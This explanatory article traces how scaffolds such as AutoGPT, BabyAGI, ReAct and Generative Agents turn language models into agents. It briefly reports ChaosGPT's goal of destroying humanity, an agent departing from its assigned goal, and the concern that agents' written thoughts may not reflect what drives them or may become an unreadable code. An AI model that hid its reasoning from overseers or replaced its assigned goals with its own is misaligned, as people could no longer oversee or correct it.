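# Scaffolded language agents: whether agency lies in the model, the loop around it, or both

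## What a language agent is, and what is in dispute

A language agent is a language model joined to an ordinary computer program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the commands in its output and stores the results, so that the two together can work on a task for minutes or hours. If someone pastes a crashing program into a chat window and asks a model how to fix it, the model replies with a diagnosis and a corrected version, and nothing more happens until the person runs the code and reports the result. In a language agent, a small surrounding program sends the same model the broken code, runs the correction it returns, and adds the new error message to the text for the next call. This cycle repeats until the tests pass or the money runs out.

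The model is the same in both cases, but the first ends with advice and the second often ends with a working program. Researchers disagree about whether this difference comes from a capacity the model already had, from the loop, or from something that only the combination has.

### The parts and their names

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the small units in which the model handles text. Bowdoin College's *AI Glossary* puts one at about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities for one token. To produce a paragraph, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again,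 repeating this a hundred times or more. The context window is the limited amount of text that the model can take into account in one call, and text outside it has no effect on that call. In the spring of 2023, the standard version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had a window of about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words.

Developers train these models in stages. They first adjust the weights until the network predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model that receives a question about a broken program may well continue with three more questions of the same kind, since a page from a programming forum could go on that way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in its documentation that models at this stage are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers largely fix this with instruction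 tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, they have the model produce outputs, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text can help the model reach its answer, much as written figures help a person do long division. It may still be a poor record of how the model reached that answer.

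The program around the model is called the scaffold or, since about 2025, also the harness. AISafety.info defines scaffolding as code built around a language model to augment its capabilities, excluding code that changes the model's internals. A tool call is a piece of the model's output that the scaffold recognizes as a command, such as a web search or a file edit, and executes. Not every scaffolded model is an agent. In *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, Beren Millidge (2023) mentions a program that summarizes a book by chaining many model calls, and nobody would say such a program has a goal of its own. Stephen Fowler's *Scaffolded LLMs* (2023) treats language agents as one subclass of scaffolded systems.

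Folk psychology, a term from philosophy, is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs and desires. For example, we might say that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. People immediately explain a debugging agent's behavior the same way ("it thinks the fault is in the date function, so it's rewriting that"). In the agent's case, unlike the woman's, a file may contain a sentence to that effect.

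### Why a text predictor did not look like an agent

Before 2023, many people who thought about language models held, with good reason, that they were not agents. Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* includes remarks by the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote that OpenAI's GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent" and seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, writers on AI safety spent the 2010s arguing over which of several imagined AI designs was safest, and in September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that models like GPT fitted none of them.

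Part of the case against locating agency in the model alone is that a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. If someone calls it twice with the same text, the second run starts from the same state as the first. A chat seems continuous only because the chat software resends the whole transcript each time. Because the model has no record of what it did a minute ago, it cannot persist in a plan by itself.

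The model also has no channel to the world. A forward pass produces a list of probabilities, and a person or program must act on the resulting text before a file changes or an email is sent. Taken alone, this is a weak consideration, because anyone with a little programming skill can write a program that supplies the channel and stores the transcript.

A deeper argument concerns training. Pretraining rewards the network for matching existing text. The network's outputs never change the text it has to predict next, so pretraining doesn't favour outputs for their effects. By contrast, when a program learns chess by reinforcement learning, its reward depends on where its moves lead. The training text also comes from a vast number of people with incompatible aims, and much of it, such as dates, tables and lists of parts, doesn't express anyone's aim. A good predictor has to continue a burglar's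 plan as fluently as a detective's, so it would be odd to attribute either one's wishes to it.

This reasoning depends on the model's outputs being separate from its training data. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* considers what happens as a model's outputs increasingly affect the world from which its later training data come. Training could then select for computations that reduce prediction error by changing the world, though this need not mean the model "wants" anything in the ordinary sense.

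Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to a base model on its own. Chalmers had already suggested that GPT-3 might be an engine that could drive many agents, in which case those larger systems would be the ones to assess for agency.

### AutoGPT

The larger systems became public on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small Edinburgh software company, uploaded a program called Auto-GPT (later AutoGPT) to GitHub, a code-sharing site (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Fortune). Significant Gravitas said in its description of *Auto-GPT* that the program would chain together the model's "thoughts" to "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". A user typed in a few goals in English, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly to split them into subtasks, work on these with web searches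 and files, and choose what to do next.

A similar program, BabyAGI, appeared at about the same time. Its maker, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, told Kahn that he was not a software developer. His original version produced tasks and responses but did not act on them, an ability other people soon added. Kahn described people using versions of these programs to find sales prospects for a business, research products, and develop, test and debug software. He wrote that GPT-4 by itself "normally just outputs words". Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told him that these systems were potentially much more powerful than the models inside them and that it was easy to imagine scenarios in which they would be hard to control, though he considered the bill from OpenAI the most immediate danger.

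Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), posted less than two weeks after the release, shows how abruptly this unsettled people. Herd writes about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and he prefaced the piece by saying he was "suddenly unsure of everything in alignment". He thought the loop gave GPT-4 several abilities central to human intelligence: holding to a goal and dividing up the work, reflecting on earlier thoughts, and remembering what has happened in the task so far. He had expected somebody to build this eventually, but he was surprised by how easy it had been. BabyAGI had taken about three days, and GPT-4 had written its code.

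One user had already started a copy, ChaosGPT, with the goal of destroying humanity, which gave Herd what he called his first visceral fear of the subject. He was also quite hopeful in the same post, because these agents receive their goals and reason about them in English, which he thought might make them far easier to understand than anyone had expected.

The programs worked poorly as tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT* (2023), noted that the project had become the most popular on GitHub and had accomplished almost nothing. It got distracted, fell into loops and left work half finished, and the favourable reports were mostly about things that GPT-4 or the Bing search assistant could do without it. A reader who had spent several days with both programs commented under Herd's post that the agents lost track of the task even when it was to write a series of blog posts from a list. He concluded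 that he had underestimated how much his own constant hints and corrections contributed when he used the model in a chat. The chat was therefore also a loop, in which a person guided the model.

AutoGPT showed that "it only predicts text" no longer settled whether a system was an agent, since a few days of programming could supply the memory and the channel that the model lacked. It did not show that GPT-4 in a loop made a competent agent. Mowshowitz concluded that GPT-4 has no goals in its base configuration, but that a safety plan relying on this fails once people wrap code around the model, which they had shown they would do at the first opportunity.

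As of late 2026, people and companies use these agents widely, especially for writing software. Developers now train the models to work in the loop by rewarding success on long tasks with tools, so "a pure text predictor in a wrapper" no longer fairly describes most of these agents.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about these systems often run together three questions that can have different answers.

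One question is whether the composite (model, scaffold and stored text taken together) is an optimizer. The debugging loop takes many different broken programs to the same small set of outcomes, those in which the tests pass, and it can recover when one of its own fixes makes matters worse. If an optimizer is defined only by this pattern of behaviour, the loop plausibly qualifies. A stricter definition requires the system to search internally through options and score them against an objective that it represents somewhere. AutoGPT's ranked list of tasks looks a little like such a search, conducted in English over many calls, but whether the resemblance is enough is debatable. Under either definition, one can ask whether the whole system optimizes without knowing which part is responsible.

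People disagreed from the start about which part of a language agent makes it goal-directed. Under Herd's post, one commenter argued that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to navigate the world, even a bare-bones wrapper should have brought it out, so AutoGPT's failure was evidence against the whole approach. Another disagreed, based on his attempts to run long games of Dungeons & Dragons in ChatGPT. He found that ChatGPT lost track of the game without scaffolding, and that the game improved a lot when a new conversation began from a summary of the old one. His next idea was to have a second model call prune the record after every exchange. His evidence is informal, but it counts against the assumption that the wrapper hardly matters.

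Sarah Constantin, whose objections Mowshowitz reports, doubted that either part had what a dangerous agent needs. She thought such an agent needs both a causal model of the world and a goal that stays the same when the agent's way of describing the world changes. She expected neither in the 2020s. Mowshowitz answered that years of tinkering with wrappers could probably produce goals as stable as human ones, and that he could not see how a functioning model of the world could leave out causes.

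Calling these systems agents has not settled the dispute. Alignment Forum's *AI "Agent" Scaffolds*, a wiki entry last updated in March 2025, says that people call them agents but adds that they "don't obviously have goals of their own". Much depends on what "of their own" means. A goal that a user typed into a settings file is in one sense the user's, but it can still steer the system for hours.

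The remaining question is whether the written goals and thoughts are a reliable account of the system. When the programmer Corin (*Auto-GPT*, 2023) ran the program that April, it saved his goals to a settings file. In its first cycle, it printed a thought, that it needed to determine the state of the financial market, and a plan to begin with a Google search. This reads like a folk-psychological explanation, with a desire, a belief about what would serve it, and an action. But the printed thought is model output, and it could appear without having caused the search that followed. By June 2023 Fowler was arguing that optimism about natural language inside such systems might be premature, and a commenter on Herd's post had already pointed out that agents might come to think in a compressed code if that proved more efficient than English.

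A composite could optimize very effectively for something other than what its files describe, and even completely accurate files would not guarantee that it gets much done.

### Files or weights

The answers matter to anyone with limited time to decide whether an agent is safe to run. They can inspect the agent's files or the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The files hold the goals, plans, notes and often a log of commands, and anyone can open them in a text editor. AISafety.info observes that most of a model's reasoning takes place inside the network, in arrays of numbers that people do not yet know how to interpret, whereas reasoning that passes through the scaffold is typically visible. Millidge describes the model as a black box in the middle of a scaffold, with much of its behaviour fixed in training and no simple way to repair it afterwards. The code that manages the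 memory, by contrast, is easy to understand and replace.

If the agent's goals come from its files, an inspector can read them there and change them by editing a line. If they come from the model's weights, a harmless-looking goal file offers little assurance, and the same tendencies may reappear under a different scaffold. The inspector would then have to test the model in many situations, examine its internals as far as current methods allow, or investigate how its developer trained it.

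In the comments to his post, Herd described an agent that departed from the goal it was given. Somebody had told one of the early agents to produce paperclips, the standard example in writing about AI risk of an innocent goal that a powerful system pursues to catastrophe. The agent produced text about that danger and turned to researching the alignment problem instead. Herd could not remember where he had seen this, so it is weak evidence. He thought it happened because text on the internet ties paperclips closely to the alignment problem, and because OpenAI had trained ethical safeguards into GPT-4. If he was right, someone who read only the goal file would have wrongly predicted the agent's behavior, because the cause of the change was in the model's weights. The change was benign, but Herd warned against taking comfort from it, because an agent has such safeguards only if its underlying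 model does, and even then they were unreliable.

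## The loop that turns predictions into actions

Most language agents run on some version of one short algorithm:

```
state = goal, instructions, list of available commands
repeat:
    prompt  = build_prompt(state)
    text    = sample(model, prompt)
    command = parse(text)
    if command is "finish" or the budget is spent: stop
    result  = execute(command)
    state   = update(state, text, result)
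```

For the debugging agent, the state begins as the broken program, a request to fix it, and a note on how to ask for a file edit or a test run. The model might write two sentences of reasoning, then one line asking for a test run in the agreed format. The parser picks out that line, and the scaffold runs the tests and adds their output to the state for the next turn. Only the fourth line of the algorithm uses the neural network, and the rest is ordinary code that a programmer could write in an afternoon.

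The same loop fits into two lines of notation. Let s(t) be the state at turn t, a(t) the text that the model produces, and o(t) the observation that comes back:

```
a(t)   ~ P( · | s(t))
s(t+1) = U(s(t), a(t), o(t))
```

The squiggle means "drawn at random from". The model supplies P, a probability distribution over possible texts, given the state. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) define a language model the same way in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*. The scaffold supplies U, the rule for updating the state, as well as the prompt builder, the parser and the test for stopping. The observation comes from outside both, from a file system or a website, although the scaffold controls how much of it to pass on.

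P has no t because the weights are the same at every turn, so anything the agent learns during a run has to be stored in s, or in files that the scaffold can read back into s. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Phronix*, which describes a system that lets agents reuse what earlier runs worked out. They attribute capability to the model and say that reliability and memory "come from the loop around it". They are right about memory, but reliability also depends on the model, since a model that makes fewer mistakes makes a more reliable agent.

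The simplest U appends everything to a growing transcript. If each turn adds k tokens and the scaffold resends the whole transcript every time, the model processes k + 2k + … + nk tokens over n turns, or roughly kn²/2, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the tokens processed. Devarajan and colleagues describe one run in which an agent added performance tracing to a genomics program using 50 tool calls and 2.84 million input tokens, an average of nearly 57,000 tokens per call. The standard GPT-4 of 2023 could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, so scaffolds of that period had to cut, summarize or file away part of the state long before finishing a task of this size.

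### ReAct

The pattern predates AutoGPT by about six months. In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined two lines of work that researchers had mostly kept apart. Chain-of-thought prompting got models to reason in writing without looking anything up. Other systems had models issue commands with little or no written reasoning in between. ReAct, short for "reason and act", alternates written reasoning with commands.

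An agent ordinarily picks its action from a set A, such as the searches it can run or the drawers it can open. Yao and colleagues make a small formal change by enlarging the set to A ∪ L, where L is all of language, and they call an action from L a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the transcript and returns no observation, so o(t) in the notation above is empty for that step. It matters only because it is added to the state, which the model's later outputs depend on.

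One of the handwritten examples in the model's prompt, which show the intended format, has three turns. Its question mentions a musician who wrote a song about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and asks whom Matt Groening named him after. The available commands are *search*, which returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page; *lookup*, which finds the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase; and *finish*, which submits an answer.

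In the first turn, the thought is that the musician is irrelevant and the next step is to search for Milhouse. The search returns a sentence about who voices the character and who created him. The second thought, which could only be written after that search, is that the paragraph doesn't give the origin of the name and the next step is to look up "named after". The lookup returns a sentence about President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. The third thought is that Milhouse was named after Nixon, the command is *finish* with Nixon's name, and the loop stops.

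The researchers used PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, without changing its weights. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, then made the comparison conditions by deleting parts of those examples. Deleting the thoughts left examples of acting alone, and deleting the actions and observations left examples of reasoning alone. They tested the prompts on four benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, and FEVER has claims to check against Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. WebShop is a mock online store with over a million products. The figures are percentages of tasks done correctly, and those for ALFWorld come from the best of six prompts.

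| Examples in the prompt show | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Reasoning and acting (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

On the question-answering tasks, the gains were modest, and on HotpotQA the full loop did slightly worse than reasoning without access to Wikipedia. The researchers read 200 transcripts to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone, and in another 23% of ReAct's failures the search returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover. The best scores, 35.1 on HotpotQA and 64.6 on FEVER, came from hybrids that switched between ReAct and a vote over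 many chains of thought. Systems trained specifically for these benchmarks scored 67.5 and 89.5.

The loop helped far more on tasks that required taking actions. On ALFWorld, ReAct's best result was 71%, against 45% for acting alone and 37% for an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations per type of task. Without written thoughts, the model failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of where things were in the house. The content of the thoughts seemed to matter too, since the best score fell to 53% when the researchers restricted the thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal. On WebShop, expert human shoppers still did much better than ReAct, at 59.6%.

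*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation. It attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resemble the task, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could disrupt the results. This account is plausible because Yao and colleagues wrote separate examples for each of ALFWorld's six task types, so the model in the original experiment always saw two solved cases of the same type. Their comparison shows that the model did better with examples that included thoughts than with the same examples without them, but it can't show that the model was planning rather than filling in a familiar template.

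When only prompted, the smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse with ReAct than with any other method tested. After the researchers trained them on 3,000 successful transcripts, ReAct became their best method. Evidently, a model that works poorly in a loop can learn to do it well.

### What AutoGPT and BabyAGI added

ReAct runs on HotpotQA were limited to seven steps and to questions with definite answers. AutoGPT dropped both restrictions. It also dropped ReAct's worked examples, since GPT-4 had been trained to follow instructions and could work from a description of the task. The user supplied a name, a role and up to five goals, which the scaffold included in every prompt because the model had no memory of earlier turns.

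A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, reproduces much of the rest of the prompt. Its numbered list of commands included running a Python file, sending a tweet, doing nothing, and "task_complete", which shut the program down. Whether the job counted as finished therefore depended on a sample from the model. The prompt also offered helper agents running on the cheaper GPT-3.5 for simple tasks. Its performance evaluation section included instructions to "constructively self-criticize your big-picture behavior constantly" and to remember that every command has a cost.

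AutoGPT's self-criticism thus came from instructions in its prompt. In an overview of such agents, Weng (2023) lists reflecting on past actions and breaking large tasks into subgoals among the components that complement the model. An instruction to reflect produces text about past mistakes, which may improve the next action. Unlike a failing test, however, that text adds no new information about whether the work is right.

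BabyAGI organized its work around a queue of tasks. Nakajima had set out to build an autonomous startup founder, and he told Fortune that he saw its use as a general task agent only after a friend named it. He counted 140 lines in the script, 105 of them code. According to LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, it uses three prompts, one to carry out a task, one to create new tasks and one to put the list in order.

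Suppose the objective is to find a venue for a small conference, and the first task is to list candidates. The script takes that task off the queue, has the model carry it out, and stores the answer in a database so it can retrieve related results later. The model then gets the objective and the answer, and proposes further tasks, perhaps comparing prices or checking dates. A final call to the model reorders the queue, and the cycle repeats in what the project's description, *babyagi*, calls an infinite loop.

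This arrangement blurs the division between U and P. The programmer specified a queue that is reordered after every task, but the model fills the queue and chooses the order, so part of the state update is model output. Because the original version never acted on its responses, the "result" of a task was only more text from the model. In effect, o(t) came from P as well, and no information from outside the model could show that it was wrong. If the queue had contained "book the venue", the stored result would have been a paragraph about booking a venue, and the model would have treated the task as done on the next call.

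### Why the agents of 2023 broke down

The most conspicuous failure was repetition. Yao and colleagues had already seen ReAct repeatedly produce the same thought and command, and they suspected the cause was their sampling method, which always took the most probable token. Under that method, identical states produce identical actions. If a command fails and the error message adds little to the transcript, then s(t+1) is almost the same text as s(t), and the most likely continuation is to try the command again. Each repeat makes another more likely, because a fourth identical search is less surprising in a transcript that already contains three. Random sampling can stop the repetition, but not reliably.

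Repetition was also expensive. GPT-4 cost three cents per thousand input tokens, so a prompt that filled its context window cost about 24 cents, and fifty such turns without progress cost about twelve dollars.

Agents also lost track of their progress. AutoGPT kept the goals in the prompt, but the record of what it had already tried competed for space with web pages and file contents. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the finite context window for these agents going "off the rails". Some developers explained the repetition the same way, saying that an agent with no record of having done a subtask did it again.

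Errors also accumulated. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At p = 0.95, an agent completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) and a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. At p = 0.99, it completes the 20-step task about 82% of the time, and its chance of success doesn't fall to 36% until the task is about 100 steps long. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore lets the agent complete tasks about five times as long with the same chance of success.

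Both assumptions behind this arithmetic are shaky, though people often cite it as a law about agents. Errors are not independent. Suppose the agent never fails a step on half of all tasks and succeeds at 0.90 per step on the other half. The average success rate per step is still 0.95, but the agent now completes 56% of 20-step tasks because it always finishes the easy ones. Dependence can also lower the completion rate. Once the model writes an invented fact into the state, the fact stays there, looks just like a true one, and later steps build on it.

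The assumption that nobody corrects anything matters even more. If the agent notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, a raw success rate of 0.95 becomes an effective 0.99. Whether it can do this depends largely on o(t). A debugging agent gets an error message that it didn't write and can use it to undo a bad edit, while a market-research agent gets web pages that rarely show that its summary was wrong. The early agents also lacked the person whose corrections keep an ordinary chat on course.

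### What a memory adds in principle

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) asked whether feeding a model's outputs back to it is only useful in practice or also expands the set of things the system can compute.

A model that takes in at most a few thousand tokens and always picks the most probable continuation is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of possible situations and a fixed response to each. Such a device cannot, for example, check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets balances, because the number of open brackets can exceed what it can distinguish. A Turing machine overcomes such limits by adding an endless tape to a finite controller. At each step the controller reads the symbol in one cell. That symbol and the controller's current state determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one cell left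 or right, and which state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a suitable starting tape. The one Schuurmans chose, U₁₅,₂, needs only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

His construction replaces the controller with a language model. The memory is a dictionary that stores strings under names, with an entry for each tape cell in use, an entry *i* for the position of the head, and an entry *op* for the name of the next prompt. Each of the 15 states is a stored prompt. In each cycle, the scaffold fetches the prompt named in *op*, inserts the symbol from the current cell, and calls the model. It then searches the output for assignments of the form name = "value" and writes them into the dictionary. The cycle repeats until *op* contains "halt".

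In state A, for example, the rule for the symbol 1 is to write 1, move right and stay in A, and the rule for 0 is to write 0, move right and go to state B. If the head is at cell 42 and the cell contains a 1, the scaffold inserts that 1 into a short if-then statement in the prompt, after several solved examples of such statements. The correct output is a line that sets cell 42 to 1, adds one to *i*, and makes A the next prompt. The parser carries this out, and the next cycle starts at cell 43.

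The proof then reduces to a finite check. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state has the same rule for both symbols, which leaves 29. Schuurmans ran all 29 prompts through Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an instruction-trained relative of the model in the ReAct experiments, with the randomness turned off and the weights unchanged. The model gave the right output every time. If every step matches the Turing machine's, then by induction the entire run does, however long it is. He also restricted the parsing code to operations that a finite automaton could perform, so that the extra computational power couldn't come from the Python program.

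The model and parser are therefore each finite, and a dictionary by itself computes nothing, so only the combination is universal. Universality is thus a clear example of a property that the loop has and the model lacks, provided the memory can grow without limit. No real disk can, but the same is true of any laptop, and we still call laptops general-purpose computers.

The proof shows only that an existing language model can act as a very simple controller. The construction uses the model as a table with 29 rows, and an actual 29-row table would be faster and make no mistakes. Even this took some effort, since not every model Schuurmans tried could do it, and he never got reliable answers to statements with an "else" in them. Success also depended on perfect accuracy. At one mistake per thousand steps, a thousand-step computation, which is very short for a Turing machine, would come out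 right only about 37% of the time.

We can't infer which goals a system pursues from the fact that it is universal. A universal machine can run a program that plays chess to win, one that plays to lose, or one that prints zeros forever. The starting tape determines which one it runs, and in this construction a person writes the tape. For language agents, the proof shows that some arrangement of model, prompts and memory could carry out any goal-directed procedure that a computer can. But it gives no reason to think that a particular agent, with its own prompts and weights, is carrying one out. Whether the loop counts as an optimizer therefore needs a separate argument.

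### Millidge's natural language computer

Schuurmans compared the model to a computer's processor and the dictionary to its memory. Beren Millidge came to a similar comparison in April 2023 by looking at what people were building. He compared the model to the processor and the context window to the working memory, which is small but immediately available. A database of stored text corresponds to the disk, tools correspond to the drivers that let a computer control a screen or a printer, and the scaffold corresponds to the program. He estimated that GPT-4 performed roughly one operation per second, counting the production of about 100 tokens as one operation, and that its context window made it comparable to the Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s.

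A digital computer stores instructions and data in the same form, as bits, and only convention keeps them apart. Millidge pointed out that a prompt works the same way, because the model receives everything as text. A goal that the user typed and a sentence that the agent copied from a web page reach the model in the same stream of tokens, and either may steer what comes next. Developers had begun to reserve a protected region for instructions, the system prompt, but in 2023 Millidge described this convention as still forming.

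Millidge was explicit that the analogy fails in places, mostly at the processor. A chip's operations are exactly specified, while an instruction to summarize a document has any number of acceptable results, and the quality of the summary varies with the model and the wording of the request. Even with the randomness turned off, he noted, the same prompt could give different outputs because of how graphics chips schedule their arithmetic. Programmers can stack many layers of software on a chip because they can trust each layer almost completely. Chains of model calls lacked that reliability, and he expected that they would need some counterpart to the error-correcting codes that repair flipped bits in hardware, one that corrected errors in meaning.

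The other difference he saw was an advantage. A chip has a fixed list of instructions, whereas a model will attempt nearly any operation that someone can describe in a sentence, including ones the scaffold's programmer never thought of. This also makes it hard to predict what an agent will do from its scaffold alone. BabyAGI's code is only 105 lines long, but it is the same whether the objective is to plan a conference or disrupt one.

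## Goals, plans and memories kept as text

The sentence that states BabyAGI's objective, like any other sentence in a file, has no effect until the scaffold retrieves it, usually to copy it into a prompt. Its effect then depends on its position in the prompt and on the other instructions there.

Suppose a debugging agent's notes include the sentence "The date function returns UTC." If the scaffold prints it under the heading "Goal", the model will probably rewrite the function until it does return UTC. If the heading is "Known facts", the model trusts the function and looks for the fault elsewhere. If the sentence is step 4 of a numbered plan, the model leaves the function alone until it has finished the first three steps. The scaffold's template therefore determines whether the sentence works as a goal, a belief or part of a plan, though whether it deserves to be called a belief is a separate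 question.

AutoGPT put goals in every prompt because they are short and always apply. Memories accumulate, so the scaffold has to select which ones to include.

### The villagers of Smallville

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes an early and much-copied way of choosing which memories to include in the model's prompt. The researchers built Smallville, a simulated village of 25 characters, similar to the computer game *The Sims*. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT produced the behaviour of all 25, so the characters differed only in their stored text and their surroundings. Each character started with a one-paragraph description, which the scaffold split into first memories. John Lin's paragraph described him as a pharmacist who loves to help people and lives with his wife, Mei, and his son, Eddy.

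As the simulation runs, the scaffold records what each character perceives in short sentences, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" or "The refrigerator is empty". These observations go into the character's memory stream, a list that also records when the scaffold created each entry and when it last retrieved it. Before it asks the model what the character will do or say, the scaffold scores every entry against the current situation:

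```
score = w1 · recency + w2 · importance + w3 · relevance
```

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the entry.
- Importance is a rating from 1 (mundane) to 10 (extremely poignant), which the scaffold asks the model for when it creates the entry.
- Relevance measures similarity of meaning. A language model converts the entry and the current situation into embeddings, long lists of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

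The scaffold rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them with all weights set to 1. It puts the highest-scoring entries into the prompt until the space runs out.

Imagine that there is room for only one more entry, and that a friend asks the character Maria how things are going with Klaus. One candidate records that she asked Klaus, her secret crush, on a date, and the scaffold last retrieved it 30 hours ago. The other records that she cleaned up her room, an hour ago. The model rated events like these 8 and 2 for importance. If the entries in her stream range from 0 to 40 hours old and from 1 to 10 in importance, and we make up plausible values for relevance, the scores are:

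| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked Klaus on a date | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.91 |
| Cleaned up her room | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 1.23 |

The date ranks first because of its relevance. Without that column, the cleaning would be slightly ahead, at 1.08 to 1.01. If the friend had asked about housework instead, the cleaning would have ranked first by a wide margin.

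An entry loses only about 18% of its raw recency in 40 hours, but rescaling stretches that small difference over the whole range from 0 to 1. Retrieving an entry also resets its recency, which gives it an advantage in the next retrieval. Nobody seems to have tuned the weights very carefully, yet most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026).

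### Reflections and plans

Agents with only observations to draw on gave poor answers to questions that called for judgment. When the researchers asked Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met often but only in passing. The scaffold therefore has the model write reflections, general conclusions drawn from the record, whenever the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150. This happened two or three times a day.

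The scaffold shows the model the 100 latest entries and asks for the three most salient questions they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. It retrieves memories for each question, asks the model for insights that cite the entries supporting them, and stores these insights in the same stream. It can later retrieve them in the same way as things the character saw. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. With reflections available, he chose Maria, who also does research.

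When the researchers asked the model what Klaus should do at a given moment without giving it a plan, it had him eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and one. To prevent this, the scaffold prompts the model for the day's agenda in five to eight parts, splits these into hours, and splits the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. It stores the plan in the memory stream as well.

The scaffold can also revise the plan during the day. At each time step, it gives the model the character's latest observations and prompts it to decide whether the character should react or carry on. When John sees his son Eddy taking a short walk, the scaffold retrieves what John knows about him, including that Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk while he thinks about it. The model suggests that John ask about the composition. The scaffold then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates the conversation.

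A stored goal could affect many characters. The researchers gave Isabella, who runs the café, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, she invited people and decorated the café. Twelve other characters heard about the party, and five came. But stored goals could also drift. Other characters suggested things that didn't suit Isabella, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely said no. Later, when asked, she said she was very interested in English literature. The researchers suspected that instruction tuning had made the characters too cooperative, in which case the model's weights also affected what accumulated in her file.

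To find out which kinds of memory mattered, the researchers interviewed the characters after the two days. They asked 25 questions about the characters' identities, memories, plans, reactions and reflections, such as who was running for mayor. The model answered with all of the character's memories, or with some or all of them removed. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the character's life also wrote answers. Then 100 evaluators ranked the five answers to each of five questions by believability, and TrueSkill, a rating system related to chess's Elo, converted the rankings into scores.

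| Answers based on | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers' own writing | 22.95 |
| No stored memories | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. Because the model was the same throughout, the study is good evidence that the stored text made the characters' answers more believable. It doesn't show that the text made them better at completing tasks, since the evaluators judged interviews. The paper reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the full system and the one without memories. This gap is smaller than it sounds, because a standard deviation in TrueSkill measures uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more rankings come in, and not how much the answers vary.

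### Programs and lessons

A text store can also hold instructions for a computer. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 plays Minecraft, a game without a fixed goal in which players gather materials to make better tools. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out, and revises the program when the game reports a problem, such as the character being two planks short. If a separate call to GPT-4 judges that the task is done, the scaffold adds the program to a skill library, indexed by the embedding of a short description. For each new task, the scaffold puts the five best-matching programs into the prompt, and GPT-4 can use them as parts of a new one. A stored program does what its code specifies each time another program calls it, unlike a memory in Smallville, which can only influence what the model writes next.

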